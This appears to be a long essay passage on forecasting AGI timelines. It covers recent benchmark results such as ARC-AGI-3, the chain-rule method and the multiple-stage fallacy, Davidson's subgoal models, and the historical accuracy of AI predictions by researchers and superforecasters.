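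Discounting a success is sometimes right, as it was with chess. But the forecaster needs a reason based on how the machine succeeded, ideally written down before the result came in. One such reason is that the machine can search positions but can't do anything else. A forecaster who argues that a task can't have required intelligence because it turned out to be possible would dismiss every success, including the last one before AGI.

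### A test that AI was supposed to fail

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes their design rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI." A test designed this way will show a gap when it is released, whether AGI is two years away or fifty, so the first score is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

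How long each test goes unsolved is better evidence. The first test, from 2019, went unsolved for about five years. The second test came out in March 2025, and the winning entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the 2026 contest and that the best scored 91.25 percent.

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games on a grid of colored cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that human testers could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

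By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one, according to "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

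The adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves, but the standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models. The 30-point gap between the two setups suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of earlier work.

AI might have done this well even if AGI were still far off. The test's designers believe that companies trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling the first two tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct number code for the colors in one puzzle without being given it. Something similar could have happened with the third test, though its designers knew of the danger.

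In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of such models, calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. The news site EconoTimes (2026) adds that the two scores don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economic work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian report, mentions that users were finding failures in the model that had just scored 100 percent.

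Before the result, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 had given models' limited ability to cope with new domains as a key argument that the models fell short of AGI, and they built the test to measure that ability. This is the best reason to take the result seriously. The series also has a decent record as a sign of progress. Scores on the first test jumped when reasoning models appeared, and those models soon made coding agents useful.

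Suppose that in March a forecaster gave such a jump an 80 percent chance if AGI was near and a 50 percent chance if it wasn't. The jump would then raise an estimate of 20 percent for AGI within ten years to 29 percent. If the forecaster had said 20 percent instead of 50, the estimate would rise to 50 percent. So forecasters who agree about the score can still disagree about AGI, because they differ on how surprising the score would be if AGI were far away. The speed with which the second test was beaten is a reason to prefer the smaller increase, to 29 percent.

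### Research tasks at OpenAI

ARC-AGI-3 is a sign of progress at best, because playing unexplained grid games isn't a job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents do research, which is a job, inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

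Unlike the puzzles, these tasks weren't picked because AI fails them, which is an advantage. But researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers had started with equal numbers of each and then shifted to four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the average success rate would have risen from 52 to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. The average can also understate improvement, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant who is doing well.

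Success rates also depend on what counts as success. The Rundown AI points out that in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

An agent that succeeds about half the time on a three-hour task may still be unreliable on short ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's data with a projection from benchmarks. The projection implies that the best models in September could do tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80 percent success. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. He attributes part of the gap to task selection, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

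Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15 in 100 tasks can't be done by anyone, an agent must finish 94 percent of the rest to reach an 80 percent success rate, which is a severe standard. Even so, impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain a factor of 133.

### The slowest part

A forecaster who follows only the average can get the date badly wrong. Suppose the success rates for monitoring and for serving code both rise by 20 points a year, and a job counts as automated at 95 percent. Monitoring reaches 95 percent in about ten months. Projecting the average forward from 52 percent suggests a little over two years. But serving code takes three and a half years, and until then people are still needed to get both jobs done. The chance that several such subgoals are all reached by a given date is lower than the chance for any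 one of them.

AI can speed up research long before that, because people do whatever the agents can't. In the same example, agents finish 52 percent of the tasks and leave 48 percent to people. If people's time limits the research, it can go about twice as fast, however quick the agents are. Faster research may raise the weakest rates sooner than if their past trend continued. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, partly because of its progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

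Patel could be right about AI research and still predict AGI too early. A lab can work around an AI's weakness by leaving that task to its staff, but a system that still needs people for many kinds of work isn't AGI. When AGI arrives depends on whatever AI still does worst, which is unlikely to be writing code to serve models.

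## Multiplying the probabilities of subgoals

If AGI requires AI to become good enough even at what it does worst, a forecaster needs the chance that researchers will reach every necessary subgoal by a given date. Similarly, a crewed landing on Mars would require a working rocket, a crew that survives the trip and a safe touchdown. Suppose that engineers get the rocket to work in 80 of 100 attempts. The crew reaches Mars alive in 56 of those 80, or 70 percent, and lands safely in 50 of those 56, or 89 percent. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.70 by 0.89 gives 0.50, the share of attempts that succeed.

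The general form is the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is the chance of B when A has happened. The 70 percent crew survival rate leaves out the 20 programs that never had a working rocket. A space program that can't build a rocket probably can't keep a crew alive either, so the survival rate across all 100 programs would be lower than 70 percent. Using that lower rate would make the product too small.

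Products are also very sensitive to small changes in the steps:

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |

Few people could say whether some advance in AI has an 80 or a 90 percent chance of happening in time. Over ten steps, that difference changes the overall probability by a factor of about three. The same rule implies that someone who gives a ten-step goal a 50 percent chance must give each step about 93 percent on average, and someone who gives it 10 percent must give each step about 79 percent.

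### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the chain rule to argue that transformative AGI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions. Each probability below assumes all earlier steps have succeeded.

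| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
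| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that almost any list of ten probabilities multiplies to a small number. They checked whether they had overlooked other routes to AGI or forgotten to assume, for each step, that the earlier steps had succeeded, and thought they had done neither. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than in 2023. They also assumed that such a world would have higher risks of war and regulation, so assuming success raised some of their probability estimates and lowered others.

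They invited skeptics to put in their own numbers, and said that getting above 10 percent seemed to require probabilities that felt unreasonably high. Their own probabilities average about 58 percent per step, which gives 0.4 percent over ten steps. Reaching 10 percent would take an average of about 79 percent per step, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is unreasonable.

### The ten steps at the end of 2026

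Two of the steps, robots and mass production, belong to a stricter milestone than AGI. A system that could do any desk job for a human wage would be AGI even if it had no robot body and the world had too few chips to replace every office worker. Leaving out those two steps raises the combined probability from 0.4 percent to 1.4 percent.

Robots seem to be an obstacle to the stricter milestone. Sanders pointed out that many people around the world would steer a robot for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them. If human operators at that wage can't make today's robots worth using, an artificial mind probably couldn't either.

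The 16 percent estimate for running costs is the most outdated. OpenAI estimated that Astra's ten mathematical results took about $2,000 of computing, which would buy 80 hours of work at $25 an hour, or eight hours per problem. That excludes the problems the company tried and failed to solve. It also covers only work that AI can already do, and a system able to do everything else may cost far more to run. Even so, with about sixteen years to go, a figure as low as 16 percent would be hard to defend.

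The 60 percent for algorithms also looks low. In 2023 Sanders thought it clear that researchers didn't yet have the algorithms or the data for AGI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was less sure. He guessed that machine learning from 2013 could do more or less everything its successors did, given much more computing power and some tweaking. If so, this step overlaps with the one about running costs, since the right algorithm is partly one that needs less computing power. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing almost half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. That is well short of AGI, but it suggests that current methods can still improve.

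Evidence on fast learning is mixed. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, but GPT-6 Astra quickly figured out the games in ARC-AGI-3. Fast learning also may not be necessary. Even if an AI took ten years to learn a job, a company could then make many copies of it, whereas a person who spends ten years learning the job is still only one worker.

None of the five possible derailments has happened so far, and AI progress has sped up since 2023. If the risks were the same every year, getting this far without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38 to about 45 percent.

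Christiano had a more basic objection to those five. A war over Taiwan might delay AGI without preventing it, so avoiding war isn't a necessary step. Sanders agreed that AGI could arrive by 2043 despite a war. Christiano then took the 70 percent to be a discount, the factor by which thinking about war should lower the estimate. But a list of discounts should also include reasons to raise the estimate, and this one has none. The obvious one to add is AI that speeds up AI research. Sanders agreed that this could greatly speed up progress, depending on how much it cost.

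Suppose a forecaster gives each of the first three steps 90 percent, drops the robots and the mass production, and uses 45 percent for the derailments. The product is 33 percent, about 80 times the original. Most of the change comes from the first three steps, whose combined probability rises from 3.8 to 73 percent. If each of those steps gets 70 percent instead, the product is 15 percent. The method doesn't determine whether to use 70 or 90 percent, so even forecasters who accept the same list of steps can reach very different estimates.

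### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had survived four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75 percent.

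A 2 percent forecast can be right even if the event happens. Silver's clearer mistake was in the last two stages. If he was right that the first four were coin flips, and the markets were right about the chances after that, his forecast should have been 4.7 percent, three times the product of his stages' probabilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky also accused of the fallacy, quotes his criticisms in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). The first is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 at the later stages, rather than one who had already surprised everyone four times. Knowing to account for the earlier successes may not help much, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

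Yudkowsky also thinks people overlook alternative routes to a subgoal. Suppose a goal has three necessary subgoals, and researchers could reach each one by either of two independent routes, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance of reaching each subgoal is then 75 percent, and the chance of reaching all three is about 42 percent. A forecaster who thought of only one route to each subgoal would estimate the chance of reaching all three at 12.5 percent.

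Yudkowsky's last criticism is that people prefer probabilities near the middle. The 75 percent from the markets might break down into 80 percent for one stage and 90 percent for the other, and both would have sounded overconfident in advance. Someone who avoids such high probabilities can drive the probability of anything toward zero by listing enough stages, and a skeptic has a motive to keep listing them. He advised giving up the method altogether.

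Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of subgoals to estimate the chance that cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious." Kaufman answers that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, his probability that the cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He adds that he knew of no other route to success that would change the total, and that he had no motive to add extra stages, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

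He does concede that it is hard to imagine several surprises and take them fully into account. His first version also had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which he had to fix. As one check, he suggests comparing the parts with the whole. For example, someone who gives a 50 percent chance each to a war, a war with Russia and a war with China is being inconsistent, unless they think any war would be against both.

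The chain rule is a theorem, so if a product is wrong, at least one of the factors is wrong or one of the steps wasn't necessary. Someone who thinks 0.4 percent is far too low for transformative AGI should be able to say which line of the table to change, and naming the fallacy doesn't do that. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a forecaster has a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first step, 80 percent for the second, and so on down to 50 percent for the sixth, which leaves an 8 percent chance of getting the whole estimate right. This argument uses the same method the critic was objecting to. It also assumes that one underestimate makes the whole estimate wrong, when an overestimate elsewhere could offset it.

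It is harder to say whether the method helps in practice. Kaufman notes that businesses use it all the time to predict how many people will become customers. They estimate the share of people who will complete each step toward a purchase and multiply those shares, which he says works much better than a single guess. But a business can count how many people who reach one step go on to the next, so each rate is already conditional on success at the earlier steps. Nobody can observe many worlds in which researchers found the algorithms for AGI and count how many of them also had cheap enough chips. Kaufman is right that two famous failures don't show much either, and that it would take many more examples to settle the matter.

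### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Yudkowsky's first charge is the most damaging of the three because the error can be very large even when each probability looks sensible. Suppose AGI takes ten steps, and the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 95 percent chance of success in an easy world and a 25 percent chance in a hard one. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is should give any one step a 60 percent chance, the average of the two.

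Multiplying ten probabilities of 60 percent gives 0.6 percent. But half of all worlds are easy, and in an easy world the chance that all ten steps succeed is 60 percent. The right answer is therefore about 30 percent, because the hard worlds add almost nothing.

The chain rule gives the same 30 percent to someone who uses it properly, because each success is evidence that the world is easy:

| Step | Chance that the world is easy, before this step | Chance that this step succeeds |
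|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | over 99% | 95% |

From the fifth step on, the chance stays at about 95 percent. Suppose a forecaster raises the estimates with each step, but by too little, giving 60, 70 and 75 percent for the first three steps and 80 percent for each of the other seven. Those estimates multiply to 6.6 percent, less than a quarter of the right answer.

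If the first step fails, the chance that the world is easy drops to about 6 percent, and the next step's chance of success drops from 60 to 29 percent. Because the correlation makes steps tend to succeed or fail together, it raises the chance that all ten succeed without making any single step more likely.

The steps to AGI probably share causes. A method that made AI much better at learning could produce the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs all at once, much as AI put many famous conjectures within reach in a single year. The last two hardware figures are also linked, because an AGI that is cheap to run needs fewer chips.

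Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that rapid progress would make war and regulation more likely, in which case success at the early steps lowers the chance of passing the later ones. A forecaster therefore can't just raise every product to allow for correlation. A shared cause seems most likely for the steps on algorithms, learning and cost. Raising their probabilities for those three to 90 percent each, and leaving the other seven unchanged, would increase the estimate from 0.4 to about 7.6 percent.

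### Counting too many routes

Listing many routes to AGI can make a probability estimate too high, much as listing many stages can make it too low. Suppose a forecaster lists ten routes, including larger language models, software copies of the human brain and large groups of specialized programs, and gives each a 10 percent chance of working by some date. Adding these chances gives 100 percent, which would be correct only if no two routes could both work. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

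The routes may not be independent. Perhaps every route needs much cheaper computing, which has a 15 percent chance of arriving in time, and each route then has a two-thirds chance of working. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 15 percent. Correlation raises the probability of a goal that needs every step and lowers the probability of a goal that needs only one route.

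People's preference for moderate numbers causes errors here too. Someone who has just described a route in detail may hesitate to give it only a half-percent chance of working. With twenty independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent if each has a 5 percent chance, but 9.5 percent if each has a half-percent chance. This error is harder to catch than the first because people seldom write the numbers down. They say that there are many ways to get to AGI and leave the listener to conclude that one of them will probably work.

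### Davidson's models with several subgoals

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged each step on what they knew about chips, algorithms and politics. Davidson asks what someone without that knowledge should conclude just from the idea that AGI has many parts. His example of such a goal is to have a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building more than a kilometer tall, all by 2036. Nobody would estimate the probability of that as a single event. AGI might be similar, because it has to automate driving, teaching and consulting, or because it may need separate breakthroughs in memory, planning and learning from few examples.

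In his conjunctive model, AGI arrives once researchers have reached all of several independent subgoals, in any order. Each subgoal has its own first-trial probability and count of failures from 1956, as AGI did in the simple model. The chance of having AGI within a given number of years is the chance of reaching one subgoal in that time, raised to the power of the number of subgoals.

Going from one subgoal to 100 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 6.9 percent, though one might expect it to fall. It rises because Davidson holds the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25 percent, whatever the number of subgoals. He had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose 1 in 300 and doesn't want to count them twice, so the more subgoals he assumes, the easier he makes each one.

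The middle columns below follow from his formula for a single subgoal.

| Subgoals | First-trial probability of each | AGI by end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036 | AGI by 2036, if not by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 300 | 17.6% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | about 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| 100 | about 2 in 5 | about 12% | about 18% | 6.9% |

With two subgoals, each has a 39 percent chance of being complete by the end of 2020, so the chance that both are complete is 15.4 percent. By 2036 that chance rises to 20.0 percent. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2020, its chance of arriving by 2036 is the 4.6-point increase divided by the 84.6 percent chance that it hadn't arrived, or 5.4 percent.

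With more subgoals, early success is less likely because every subgoal would have to be achieved early. The total probability for the century is fixed, so lowering it in the early decades raises it in the later ones, which include 2021 to 2036. The effect is also modest for other starting points. A first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 in the simple model gives 1.5 percent by 2036, and the equivalent with 100 subgoals gives 2.9 percent.

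The result reverses if the forecaster doesn't make the subgoals easier. Two subgoals at 1 in 300 each have only a 6 percent chance of both being completed within 100 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 1.4 percent.

It can also reverse if the forecaster fixes the chance over a longer period. Davidson describes how a forecaster could reach a very low estimate by starting from 1 in 1,000, assuming 100 subgoals and fixing the chance over 500 years. His formula then gives about 0.5 percent for the first century and about 0.1 percent for 2021 to 2036. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that AGI is that hard, given how many ambitious technologies took less than a century, but he gives the idea some weight.

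In Davidson's sequential model, researchers have to take the steps in order and can finish at most one a year. Three subgoals that take 10, 20 and 30 years are complete after 30 years if people work on them in parallel, but after 60 in sequence. This makes AGI even less likely in the early decades and even more likely in the later ones. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI overtakes that of the simple model after about fifty years. Davidson would limit the number of steps, because he doesn't think anyone in 1956 could reasonably have ruled out AGI by 2020.

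All of this depends on the forecaster not knowing which subgoals are complete. The conjunctive model assumes only that at least one was still open at the end of 2020. With two subgoals, that leaves a 56 percent chance that exactly one remained and a 44 percent chance that both did. Here is how the estimate changes when the forecaster learns more:

| What the forecaster knows at the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
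|---|---|
| At least one subgoal is open | 5.4% |
| One particular subgoal is open, and the other may or may not be | 4.0% |
| One subgoal is complete and the other is open | 8.9% |
| Both subgoals are open | 0.8% |

Pointing to one gap, such as long-term memory, therefore lowers the estimate fairly little, because the model already assumed that something was missing. Pointing to two gaps cuts the estimate by a factor of almost seven if they are independent. Davidson calls independence a fairly unrealistic assumption, though it has to hold only approximately, and only for two of the subgoals. If one advance could close both gaps, they should count as a single obstacle.

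## How forecasters have misjudged difficulty

Any AGI forecast depends partly on a judgment of how hard the remaining work is. Underestimating the difficulty makes the predicted date too early, and overestimating it makes the date too late. Dates can also be wrong for other reasons, such as a funding cut that delays an easy project, but AI forecasters have clearly misjudged difficulty in both directions. The best-known forecasts from the field's first decades gave dates that were too early, and many from the past few years gave dates that were too late.

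### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, his partner in building early AI programs. They claimed that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), and they expected computers to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future." They had some evidence for this, since one computer already designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played fairly good checkers, and several played rudimentary chess.

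Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. The most famous was that a computer would be the world chess champion, which took forty years, until Deep Blue's win in 1997. Another was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. That prediction is harder to score. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the mathematician Richard Bellman responded by calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think without carefully explaining what that means. His complaint applies equally to the announcements of AGI in September 2026.

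In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, an organizer of the Dartmouth conference, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

The Dartmouth organizers had been even more optimistic in the 1950s. In a talk on AI predictions, Armstrong says they were basically expecting AGI, or something near it, from a few months' work. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider to the field. Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth about the following decades, but he also thought that AI had nearly reached its limits by 1965, which proved too pessimistic over a longer period.

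### Always about twenty years away

A few famous forecasts could be unusual. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 AI predictions dating back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a timeline for AI as capable as a person. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. They also tested a joke that forecasters always expect AI just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

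The study became known for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This was a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains. The column that they took as marking experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

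| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from very few predictions, but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers are the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely choose to work on it.

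The collection also leaves out most people who never published a date. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made well-known individual predictions before 1980. Most of them seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the survey as one prediction. So the field as a whole was probably less optimistic than its most quoted members.

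A forecaster who always says AGI is twenty years away will at first predict it too early and eventually too late. Suppose someone has made this forecast every year since 1956, and AGI arrives in 2030. Their forecasts would be too early through 2009, correct in 2010, and too late from 2011 on. We therefore can't conclude from decades of early forecasts that today's are also too early.

### The 2022 tournament

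From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in AI, climate and other fields. Others were superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

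| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because better language models raised scores on all of the tests. It was still a bad error, and the superforecasters' was worse than the experts'. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

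The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Making all the group's technology forecasts more optimistic to correct for its pessimism about AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

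Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was nearly unrelated to people's views on the long-term risks, so we can't use it to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports surveys of 738 AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The journal article appeared in October 2025, but its newest answers are now three years old.

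In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047. The forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved by thirteen in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The shift suggests that the progress surprised the researchers, since they would have had no reason to change their date if they had expected it.

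The much later date for the full automation of labor, 2116, comes from the same survey. The 2022 survey's date was 2164. In all three surveys since 2016, the date for labor has been more than sixty years after the date for tasks, although jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers before the question about all jobs. They were also told to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away.

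The form of the question also had a large effect. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task gave a date 17 years away. When researchers were instead asked for probabilities by fixed years, their answers put the 50 percent mark 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift. But both figures were shorter than the combined forecast from 2022, so the shift was probably real.

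The survey also asked about individual tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which put the mathematics in 2043 at the earliest. AI did both kinds of mathematics in 2026, at least seventeen years earlier than they expected. Researchers were less consistently pessimistic about other tasks. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, so researchers in 2016 had been more optimistic.

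### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI. In August and September 2025, it asked when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

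The experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 are close to what one would estimate from the human record alone. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved the Millennium problems at a rate of about 0.6 percent per problem per year. At that rate, the chance that someone, with or without AI, solves at least one of the six open problems is 8 percent by the end of 2027, 17 percent by 2030 and 42 percent by 2040. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

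But a solution counts only when the institute accepts it, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains that because of these rules he gave only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He was most influenced by Demis Hassabis's statement in early 2025 that DeepMind might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

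None of the 2026 solutions can satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the Riemann proof and doesn't consider a computer check sufficient. So the panel's 20 percent for 2030 could still be a sensible forecast of when the institute will accept a solution. Panelists who knew the rules may have thought an AI proof much more likely than their answers suggest.

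Another of the panel's questions avoids this problem. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), 23 percent of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the test's hardest tier, more than four years before that deadline. According to the same article, Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

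### Forecasts that were about right

Around the start of 2025, a group called AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI's progress over the year. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 forecasters' answers. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
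|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

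On the four tests scored in percent, the forecasts averaged 62.5 and the results averaged 69, a small error compared with those in the 2022 tournament. But these forecasters had an easier task because they were predicting one year ahead instead of three. About two-thirds of them also answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified.

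The forecasters' revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The forecasters also overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

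AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the accuracy of the forecasts of test scores would "naively" suggest human-level AI in 2030, the forecasters' median date. But people who expected a later date did just as well on the survey, so accurately predicting next year's scores doesn't establish when human-level AI will arrive.

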